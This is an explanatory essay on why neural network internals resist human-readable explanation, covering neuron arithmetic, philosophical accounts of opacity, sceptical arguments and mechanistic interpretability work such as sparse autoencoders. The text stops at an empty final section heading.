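# Why neural network internals resist human-readable explanation, and whether they can be decoded after training

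## What a network computes and what would count as explaining it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small units of arithmetic, some of which use the results of others as inputs. Programmers choose how the units are connected. An automatic process called training then sets the numbers, sometimes many billions of them, that determine what the network does with an input. Neural networks label photographs, help diagnose cancer and, as large language models, write prose and computer code.

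Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every number in it and repeat its calculation exactly, but may still have no idea why the network identified a tumour in one X-ray and not in another. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why networks behave as they do, and people in and around the field disagree about whether a usable explanation exists. Their disagreement is easier to follow with some understanding of the arithmetic, which is far simpler than the behaviour it produces.

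### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron, in this setting, is one unit of the network. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* builds everything else out of this unit, which in symbols is:

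y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias, which people usually count among the weights. The output y is the neuron's activation. The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a single straight line, because otherwise any stack of neurons would reduce to one weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares such functions to a simple tax system with one rule up to a threshold and another beyond it.

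The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example of a neuron whose output can be calculated by hand. Its weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its bias is 0.5, and its inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.37, and adding the bias gives 0.87. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the activation is 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13, which ReLU would set to zero.

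A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs. In the simplest networks, the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Language models work somewhat differently. They first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. Each layer reads from this list, computes something, and adds its result back in, so at any depth the list is the sum of its starting values and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP layers, which contain the neurons. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next.

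The stream is awkward to read directly, for two reasons that Elhage and colleagues spell out. One is that its individual numbers have no special standing. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, as one might rotate the axes of a map, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So "what does the 300th number in the stream mean?" may be a question with no answer. The other is crowding. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are a hundred neurons below for every number in the stream, all of them passing on their results through it. (Crowding is one motive for the idea of superposition, that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by letting them overlap.)

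A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not people have a word for it. It may correspond to a single neuron. The neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein reports in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* that the computer scientist Jason Yosinski found a neuron in an image network that responded to faces. A feature may also be spread over many numbers. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that language models write features into small portions of the residual stream, from which later layers read them.

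### Where the weights come from

Nobody writes the weights. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent improves them by small steps.

Suppose the neuron in the worked example should have produced 1 but produced 0.87, a shortfall of 0.13. Calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if each weight or the bias changed slightly, and the list of these rates is the gradient. If the error is the square of the shortfall, the rates are −0.13, −0.156 and −0.026 for the three weights and −0.26 for the bias. Negative rates mean that raising any of the weights or the bias slightly would reduce the error, so gradient descent raises them all. If each rises by one tenth of the size of its rate, the weights become 0.213, 0.3156 and 0.9026, the bias becomes 0.526, and the output rises to about 0.91.

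Language models are trained the same way, on an enormous scale. The desired output is the token that came next in a piece of text, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights together. This takes more arithmetic than running the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per weight for every training token, roughly two to compute the output and four to work backwards to the gradient.

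In ordinary software, at least in principle, a programmer had a reason for each line, and a reader can ask what it was. A network's engineers wrote its layout and the rule for taking training steps, but the steps set the weights. The only explanation for why the weight above is 0.213 is that the steps left it at that value.

### Five hundred years of arithmetic

The number of weights in a network determines roughly how long a complete record of one calculation would be. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open language model for programming, explains in its derivation. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations to process a single token. A person reading one operation per second, without sleeping, would need a little over 500 years to read the record for one token and about 100,000 years for a reply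 of 200 tokens.

The estimate needs two qualifications. It holds for dense models, in which every weight acts on every token; SemiAnalysis' *Dense model* contrasts these with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights each time. It also leaves out part of the work of attention. The fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give is

C ≈ 2N + 2 · (layers) · (context length) · (stream width)

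where C is the number of operations per token, N is the number of weights (apart from those that turn tokens into numbers) and the context length is how many tokens the model takes into account. The extra term stays comparatively small as long as the stream is wider than a twelfth of the context length. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, that covers texts of up to about 49,000 tokens. With longer texts the reader would need more than 500 years.

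People are very poorly equipped to follow a computation this long. In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, Lee (2022) contrasts the billions of steps a computer handles easily with the few dozen at which humans already struggle, and this gap is important to his case against expecting reasoned explanations from networks. Slowing the machine down would not help, as Creel (2020) argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* against an earlier view that a calculation is opaque because it runs too fast to follow. One can always examine the record afterwards, but for a large enough program this would take longer than a lifetime.

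The 500 years measure the full record of the calculation, but a long calculation can have a short description. Multiplying two million-digit numbers by the school method takes about a trillion single-digit multiplications, yet the method fits on one page and a child can learn it. We can't tell by counting operations whether a trained network has a comparable description.

### Four things that people call an explanation

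Part of the quarrel over whether networks "can be explained" comes from using one word for four different things.

The most literal candidate for an explanation is a full trace of the arithmetic. For the three-input neuron, the trace is the sum worked out above. For a language model, it is the 500-year record. A trace is complete and exactly correct, and anyone with the weights and a computer can produce one. If a trace counted as an explanation, any network whose weights we have could already be explained.

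People may instead want an account of how training produced the weights, including which examples changed them, how, and in what order. This history can matter a great deal, for instance to someone who wants to know whether a particular book shaped an answer, but it does not explain what the weights now do.

Most commercial "explanations" of automated decisions only summarize which inputs mattered. For images, the summary is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose alteration would most change the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that such a map holds only for the exact image at hand, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Even for the toy neuron, the question of which input mattered most has two correct answers, depending on whether we measure contribution to the total or sensitivity, which a saliency map measures.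 The second input contributed most (0.18) and the third least (0.09), but the output is by far the most sensitive to the third input because its weight is 0.9.

Finally, an explanation can describe the method the network uses internally. A network that adds two-digit numbers without error might have memorised a table of all the sums, or it might add the units, carry, and add the tens. Its answers would be the same either way, and a summary of which digits mattered might be too. A description of the method would show which of the two the network does, and therefore what to expect if someone found a way to feed it three-digit numbers.

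The dispute over decoding is about descriptions of the method. Engineers who insist that there is no mystery about how networks work can be right even if nobody knows how they work, because the engineers are thinking of the trace and the training procedure, while people who say that nobody knows are thinking of the method.

Chirimuuta's *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018) uses a reasonable test for understanding a method, taken from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who applied it to theories in physics. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see, in broad terms, what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. By that standard, someone understands a network if they can tell roughly what it will do with a new kind of input before running it. Researchers who know every connection in a network, and the rule that trained it, can still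 fail this test.

### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers and computer scientists have cut the subject up in several ways, and their categories help to show what exactly is missing.

Lipton first divides transparency into three kinds, according to what a person would have to understand. A model is simulatable if someone could take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and intermediate step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if there are guarantees about the training procedure, such as a proof that it will always settle on the same solution. Networks used in practice are far from simulatable. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says the limits of human thought keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A calculation that takes 500 years per token is well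 outside that range.

He is equally critical of models that people usually consider clear. A very deep decision tree, or a weighted sum over thousands of inputs, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also be an illusion. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so a reader who takes that weight at face value may draw the wrong conclusion.

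Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system as a whole carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion with particular hardware and data. Having one does not guarantee having another. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm would not reveal that fault. Creel notes that a person with the weights and an image could follow a small network's response neuron by neuron to the final classification, and in that sense would know how the code works. But they still could not say why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed, so tracing the computation does not automatically provide functional transparency.

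Søgaard asks which property of a network makes it opaque, a question the others leave open. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. He then examines five properties: size, continuity (the values vary smoothly instead of switching between yes and no), nonlinearity, instrumentality (the internal parts have no assigned meaning) and incrementality (training proceeds batch by batch, and the order of the batches affects the result). He tests each property by adding it to a small model that everyone finds clear and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

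Most of the suspected causes of opacity don't make a model opaque by themselves. Small decision trees are nonlinear but readable, small probability models are continuous and readable, and scientists routinely work with quantities that have no direct counterpart in the data. He doesn't list depth separately because he treats a long chain of nonlinear steps as a case of size. He works through a chain of two, in which the result is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. This takes a minute to check and is no harder to read than a decision tree. Only size makes a clear model inference-opaque. A reader can explain the verdict on a short film review by saying that these eight favourable words outweigh those four unfavourable ones, but for longer reviews the list becomes too long to remember. Incrementality is enough for training-opacity, even in a network with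 two weights, unless there is a guarantee that the order of the examples makes no difference.

The result about training seems solid, but the result about size is less informative than it looks. Søgaard grants that in the simplest probability models each number can be examined independently, whereas in a dense network the numbers depend on one another. A simple probability model with a billion entries is opaque in roughly the way a telephone directory is, because nobody can hold it all in mind but any single line makes sense. A weight deep inside a network makes no sense by itself, because its effect depends on what thousands of other weights have done to its input. To the objection that the five properties might cause opacity in combination, Søgaard replies that he has found no example of a small model that is inference-opaque. That is a good reason to think that size is necessary, but it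 does not show that all large models are equally opaque or that the same remedy would work for all of them. The remedy he proposes is to summarise a large model with a smaller one.

### Decoding a network or building a readable one

Post-hoc decoding means explaining a network from its internals after training, when nobody designed it to be readable. Lipton uses "post-hoc" more loosely. His post-hoc explanations include captions, pictures and lists of similar cases, which may be useful without revealing how the model works, and he cautions that developers could, deliberately or accidentally, optimise them to be plausible and misleading. Decoding also happens after training, but it aims to explain the mechanism, which he would class as transparency, though he says the division is not absolute. Decoding seeks a faithful explanation, one that describes the computation that actually produced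 the output.

The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of such models that still uses Lipton's three categories, keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. Nautilus describes how readability helped a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that was predicting which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Neural networks were right more often than any other method, but the team also had a set of readable rules, one of which was to send patients with asthma home. The rule reflected a real pattern in the data, because the hospital had always put such patients in intensive care, where they did well, but following it could have killed people. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but no one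 could have found it by reading their weights.

"Artificial neurobiology" is a descriptive name for decoding trained networks by experiment, much as biologists study brains. Researchers record activations, switch parts off and observe how the output changes. They look for features and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable function.

Researchers take three positions on explaining trained networks. Some hold that no short explanation exists, because a network's answer depends on so many small influences that any account brief enough to follow must leave out most of them. Those who pursue artificial neurobiology hold that trained networks contain real structure, which patient experiments can find and turn into usable descriptions. Others would change the goal, either by settling for narrower knowledge that is good enough for a given purpose or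 by using readable models from the start wherever a mistake would do serious harm.

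## The case that no short explanation exists

The simplest reason to doubt that anyone will ever explain a large network is that its calculations are too long to follow. Edward A. Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has developed this into an argument that depends on a definition of explanation. Other researchers reach similar conclusions without relying on the length of the calculation, and some of their arguments are harder to rebut.

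### An explanation as a short algorithm

Lee (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality*, defines an explanation as a short algorithm whose rules people have agreed to accept. An algorithm here is a series of steps that leads from data to a conclusion by definite rules. For example, a bank clerk can explain a refused loan by saying that the bank lends at most four times a customer's income, and that this customer earns £30,000 and asked for £150,000.

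In full, the argument needs four premises:

1. To explain a decision is to give a series of deductions that leads from the data to the decision by rules people accept.
2. People can follow a few dozen such deductions at most.
3. A network reaches its decision through billions of operations.
4. No series short enough to follow describes how the network got there.

The first three are enough to show that a full trace explains nothing to a human reader. Lee, in *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, predicts that if a law demanded "algorithmic transparency" without recognizing this, a bank would comply by inviting rejected customers to download several gigabytes of arithmetic. Lee has written such programs and says he has no clue how they reach a decision, though policy makers tend to assume that the programmers, at least, know. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. If everything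 follows from physics, then the interactions of protons and electrons must in principle account for the war in Ukraine, but nobody who asked why the war began would accept an answer in those terms.

Elsewhere Lee draws the much stronger conclusion that explainable AI is "unachievable in any useful form". That conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which the war comparison doesn't support. Historians explain wars by describing governments, treaties and armies, without mentioning electrons. If networks are like wars, researchers should look for larger parts instead of reading the arithmetic.

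Lee's better argument for the fourth premise is that networks are not fundamentally algorithmic. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* defines an algorithm narrowly, as a process that works in discrete steps on discrete data, comes to an end, and has all its inputs at the start. Lee argues that training is instead a feedback process in which the system acts, measures its error and changes itself in response, much like a 1960 spacecraft controller that needed no digital computer. He also points to reservoir computing, in which engineers replace a network's middle layers with an untrained physical system, such as a bundle of carbon nanotubes or a bucket of water, and train only the last layer. If a bucket of water can replace the middle layers, an ordinary network may be a laborious simulation of a process that does not work step by step.

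It is hard to get from there to "inexplicable".

A language model in everyday use has fixed weights, receives the whole preceding text before it starts computing the next token, and performs a finite number of operations on numbers of limited precision, so it meets all of Lee's conditions for an algorithm. (He expects future systems to keep learning while in use, which would change this.) More importantly, a process can fail those conditions and still be easy to explain. Lee's example of a feedback system is cruise control, which opens the throttle when the car is too slow and eases off when it is too fast. He also says that Newton's second law, F = ma, is not an algorithm, yet it is one of the best explanations in science.

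### The sorting reply

Sorting, like long multiplication, takes many steps but can be described briefly. One standard method, merge sort, puts a billion numbers in order by cutting the list in half, sorting each half the same way, and then merging the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. The halving goes about 30 levels deep and each level takes up to a billion comparisons, so the total is about 30 billion, nearly twice as many steps as in the 500-year record of a single token.

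The sentence also passes de Regt's test. Someone who understands it can predict what will happen to an untried list, and that doubling a list's length will slightly more than double the work.

So the third premise gives no support to the fourth. The case depends on whether the computation can be compressed, meaning that a description far shorter than the record would let a reader see what the network does and how. Some large networks can be compressed. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons, with room for 25 million connections, whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers give the state of all 5,000 neurons. But the wiring was simple from the outset, so we can't infer from this example how often training produces anything similar.

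Lee could fall back on his own remark that the algorithms that run neural networks are relatively simple, and that he has worked on far more complicated software. The program behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, doesn't describe any reasoning about Go. The skill is in the weights, the numbers that training produced. Merge sort has no such weights, and its one-sentence description is complete. The sorting reply defeats the argument from the number of steps, but refuting the fourth premise also requires showing that the weights can be compressed.

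In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) expects this to become harder. An explanation discards detail to fit what a reader can take in, and readers' capacity stays the same while models grow. A page of text holds about 3,000 bytes. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 billion bytes, so a one-page explanation would have to compress them by a factor of about five million. For a model ten times larger, the factor would be about fifty million. But counting weights can mislead in the same way as counting steps. Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If that is right, many of the extra weights add nothing that an explanation would have to cover. Researchers can measure how far real networks compress.

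### Can anyone read meanings back out of the hidden layers?

The computer scientist Walid Saba has an argument that would make the length of an explanation irrelevant, because it would rule out explanations of any length. In Communications of the ACM he sets it out as a proof, in which "semantics" means that internal parts stand for something:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics unless composition is invertible, so that one can get from a compound back to its parts.
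3. Composition in neural networks is irreversible.

If all three premises hold, nobody can explain a neural network. Saba takes the first premise from a paper by Browne and Swift, and the other two from a 1988 critique of neural networks by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn.

His example is a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps and has an activation of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights produce 0.87, so no one can tell from the number alone which combination produced it. The three-input neuron worked out earlier would also have produced 0.87 from inputs of 1.85, 0 and 0. In a symbolic system, by contrast, the parts of a compound remain available, along with a record of how they fit together.

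The arithmetic is right, but researchers have the weights and the full trace, so nobody has to reconstruct the inputs from the 0.87.

A better version of the objection would be that whole layers may lose information about the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in standard language models. Their proof uses the squared distance between the lists of numbers that the model computes at the last tokens of two different texts. This distance is a particularly smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero for every possible setting of the weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of settings. The researchers construct one setting that separates the two texts, which rules out the first possibility. A model with random starting weights therefore has probability zero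 of producing the same numbers for both texts, and they show that gradient descent does not move it into the thin set.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same internal state. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact text from a layer's activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations. The guarantee assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and rounding the weights to a few coarse values can break it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meets these conditions, so the remaining difficulty is recovering the text efficiently.

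This is strong evidence against the third premise, at least if "irreversible" means that the information is gone. But it does not supply the semantics that Saba says is missing, because SIPIT finds the text by running the model forwards repeatedly, which does not show what any activation stands for.

The second premise is weaker, because a process can be irreversible and still be easy to explain. Merge sort is an example, since nobody can recover the original order from a sorted list. Saba also grants that groups of hidden neurons usually represent some salient feature, such as a cat's whiskers, which is most of what someone trying to decode the network would want as a starting point.

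The conclusion doesn't follow from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument either. They observed that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", a property they called systematicity, and asked what kind of mind would have it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their case as a dilemma. If a network lacks parts that combine as words do, each act of understanding is a separate ability, and the network should fall short of people. If it has such parts, it may be just an implementation of the symbolic system that Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured.

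Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge still has defenders. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) finds no human-like systematicity in neural networks so far. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's model, which the two had presented as matching human systematicity, and found that it performed poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training data. If the defenders are right, networks would be poor models of human thought, but people might still be able to describe how they work. And as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out, Fodor and Pylyshyn used "systematicity" to mean a property of internal representations, so someone would have to decode a network to find out whether it is systematic in their sense.

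### Knowledge that may have no shorter form

The sorting reply makes everything depend on compression, and Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to expect little of it. Their argument has three premises:

1. A network that copes with the real world must hold a great deal of knowledge about it, such as how many kinds of object look in many kinds of scene.
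2. Most of this knowledge does not follow from any short set of principles.
3. A description that omits the knowledge omits most of what makes the network work.

They illustrate the idea with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to describe how to play it. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. They also reject the hope that a network could be summarised the way physicists summarise a gas, using temperature and pressure instead of the motions of trillions of molecules. Averages work for a gas because it makes no difference which molecule does what, whereas it matters a great deal which weights do what in a network that recognises both cats and teapots.

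Most strings of binary digits have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ binary descriptions that are at least k digits shorter, so fewer than one string in half a million can be shortened by even 20 digits. Trained weights are far from random strings, so this count doesn't prove that they are incompressible. But it does mean that a short description requires some regularity in what it describes, and facts such as which face goes with which name contain very little.

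Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They therefore recommend understanding networks through the code that produces them. They conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may also be far easier to understand than the resulting brains.

However, the training recipe is short only because it leaves out the training data, which one would need to get the same weights again. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) reports that GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. At four bytes each, the weights take up 6 gigabytes, so the recipe and data together are several times larger than the finished network. They also describe how the weights were produced rather than how they work.

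The sorting reply doesn't defeat Lillicrap and Kording's argument, which gives a reason to think that networks, unlike merge sort, have no short description. But their argument is about complete descriptions. A child can learn to look up a word in a dictionary that is too large to compress onto one page. Similarly, a network might hold millions of facts and retrieve them all by a few methods that people can describe. An explanation of one answer would then need only the method and the few facts involved.

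### Fitting data without finding rules

Hasson and colleagues argue that a network's success on examples it has never seen is not evidence that it has found a simple rule. The argument depends on two premises. The first is that a network can do well on new cases by interpolation, which means estimating an answer from similar examples without using the rule that generated them. The second is that modern training data covers the world so densely that most new cases fall between old ones.

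They illustrate this with a network of 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5, and tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions matched the wave inside the training range but were poor outside it. The network had not learned the true formula, which has a single adjustable number and works for every x.

Then they changed the data so that the sine wave held only in the middle and a randomly generated curve took over on either side. They retrained the same network on 30,000 points from the wider range, and it predicted new points accurately throughout. The sine formula would have failed badly outside the middle. Hasson and colleagues think that faces and language are more like this irregular curve than the original sine wave. They discuss FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million weights that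 was trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognises people who were not in its training set with 95 to 99% accuracy on common tests, but they predict that it would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones.

On this view, any rule researchers find inside a network is a by-product of regularities in the data, and the network does not use it to go beyond those regularities. Hasson and colleagues reject the term "black box" and call networks "glass boxes", because engineers specify the architecture, the learning rule and the objective and can read every weight. They compare networks to organisms. A few principles of evolution explain how organisms arise, even though no simple formula describes the organisms.

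The reply about sorting doesn't defeat the argument, because a network that interpolates may not have a method as compact as merge sort. But the argument shows only that networks *need not* contain simple rules, and some apparently develop them. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), estimates of the network's internal complexity typically fall at this point, as if it had replaced many memorised cases with something more compact.

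Even for the sine network, with its 180,600 weights, a reader can roughly predict the response to a new input from a short description. The network fills in between its examples, so it follows the wave from −5 to 5 but is unreliable at 10.

### Computations that happen to work

Grokking suggests that training sometimes arrives at compact solutions, but the experiments in Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) suggest that it can also arrive at solutions that are not compact. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, replaced neural networks with a grid of black and white cells, which is simple enough to see at a glance. The grid is filled in row by row, and at each place one of two fixed rules sets the cell's colour based on three cells in the row before. The choice of rule at each place acts as a weight. To train the grid, Wolfram flipped one choice at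 a time at random and kept each change unless it made the result worse.

In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. Training easily found solutions, which differed from run to run. A few were simple, but most had no visible plan and just happened to last 50 steps. A person can design a neat solution by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally don't find it.

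Wolfram argues that even very simple rules often produce computationally irreducible behaviour, meaning that nobody can find out what will happen faster than by running the process. He also argues that training selects whatever behaviour meets the goal, whether or not people could understand it. He concludes from this that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. He thinks that forcing the system to be understandable would make it much less powerful.

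This argument also holds against the sorting reply, which overlooks that a short description may not be enough for understanding. The rule for one of Wolfram's patterns can fit on one line, but if the pattern is irreducible, no one can use that line to predict the result without working through every step. Merge sort is easy to understand because its description is both short and enough for a reader to see how the process will end. A network could be highly compressible and still fail de Regt's test.

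The evidence for irreducibility in real networks is weaker. Wolfram judges mostly by looking at pictures, and a picture of a computer's memory halfway through a merge sort would probably look like a mess too, even though merge sort has a short explanation. He expects the processes he found to be irreducible but does not prove that they are. His grids are also tiny, and he trained them by random changes, whereas ordinary networks learn by gradient descent. Another of his models, a stripped-down language model trained on a sine wave, did learn something regular and continued the wave far beyond its training data.

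Irreducibility also allows partial explanations. There is no shortcut for computing the exact motion of every molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole still obeys simple laws. Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of computational reducibility and holds that every irreducible system contains some. He is unsure whether the pockets in neural networks reveal anything about how the networks process information, or only large-scale patterns such as the smooth curves engineers see during training.

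## The case for studying trained networks as biologists study brains

Wolfram was unsure whether the regular patterns in a trained network reveal anything about how it processes information. One way to find out is to experiment on the network's internals. Researchers who do this treat the network rather like a newly discovered organism. They expect to find working parts inside and think they can understand them one at a time without first having a theory of the whole.

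### Dissecting something that grew

Much of this work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, because both seem to produce complicated mechanisms from simple processes. Hasson and colleagues used the same comparison to argue that nobody should expect a simple formula for a trained network. Researchers trying to decode networks can accept that, because physiologists can explain organs without a formula for the body. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how organs could have evolved.

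Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that these systems are grown more than they are built. In a Stanford talk with the same title as the paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Batson compares the network's layout to a scaffold, the data to nutrients, and the training objective to the sun that the plant grows towards.

In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) wants to recover something that would help people understand a network as source code helps them understand ordinary software. He complains that people tend to treat this as either trivial or impossible, when it might just be very hard. He guesses that it is harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel with no prior knowledge of it. But cells are also very hard to understand, and biologists don't conclude that they will never understand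 them. His strategy is to understand a small part of a network rigorously and work outwards.

His examples come from InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. One of its neurons responds to cars, and its weights connect it to neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights from the window neuron are strongest near the top of the region the car neuron covers, and those from the wheel neuron are strongest near the bottom. A weight deep inside a network makes no sense by itself, but it can make sense to someone who knows what the neurons at both ends respond to. Researchers also understood the network's curve-detecting neurons well enough to write a replacement for the whole circuit by hand.

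Dissecting one network can teach us much about others only if they are similar inside. Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the same features and circuits keep forming in separately trained networks, which he compares to bats and dolphins evolving echolocation independently. He urges readers to treat these analogies with great caution. For instance, the best-known cases of convergent evolution involve abilities, while the claim about networks concerns their internal parts.

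### What neuroscientists would envy

Olah says he is struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's. His essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages.

| | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some of the neurons, with noise, for a limited number of stimuli | Every neuron, without noise, for millions of inputs |
| Wiring | Mapping the connections is a huge project, and a map would not include their strengths | Every connection and every weight is in a file |
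| Repeated parts | About 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain | About 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, because many neurons share the same weights |
| What drives a neuron | Hard to separate from whatever tends to accompany it | Researchers can construct an input that drives the neuron |
| Intervention | Possible with newer tools, such as using light to silence neurons | Anyone with the weights can switch off any neuron or edit any weight |
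| Copies | Every brain is different, and subjects and probes don't last | Different laboratories can study the identical network |

The fourth advantage is that researchers can generate images to check what a neuron detects, which people often misjudge from photographs alone. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs may be detecting a whole head, an ear, or just fur that parts in a certain way. To find out, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to make the neuron more active. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, so an image of only an eye suggests that the neuron mainly detects eyes.

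Olah adds that he is glad not to have to weigh his results against the suffering of laboratory animals.

The advantage of identical copies depends on access to the model. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says that outsiders struggle to see inside companies' models. When researchers have full access, their data is like a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025).

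### Finding the features

Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret, even though the neuron is the obvious unit to study. Batson showed his audience one that responded to computer code, Chinese text, mathematics and the hemlock that killed Socrates. Most researchers have therefore looked for other units, although *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) now argue that neurons may be suitable units.

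The search for other units starts from a guess, which Batson traces to neuroscience, that a model uses only a few concepts at any moment out of a very long list. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one place. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. For each recorded list of numbers x, it computes activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on for a long list of candidate features. Each feature has a direction, which is itself a list of numbers as long as x. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get x̂, its approximation of x. Gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity small:

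loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| + …)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the approximation. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active feature and is scaled by a factor λ that the researchers choose.

Suppose x is the two numbers (3, 4), and the list contains three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could combine (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations 3 and 4, or use (0.6, 0.8) alone, with activation 5. Both reproduce x exactly, so without the penalty they would have the same loss. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. A higher λ gives descriptions with fewer features, but they are less accurate.

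Anthropic's researchers did this with about 30 million features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One of Batson's favourites is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active when a text names the bridge in English or another language, when the input is a photograph of it, and even when someone mentions driving from San Francisco to Marin, a route that crosses it. But Batson found this unsatisfying too, because the feature doesn't show how the model recognised the bridge or what it did with the information.

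### Replacing the neurons

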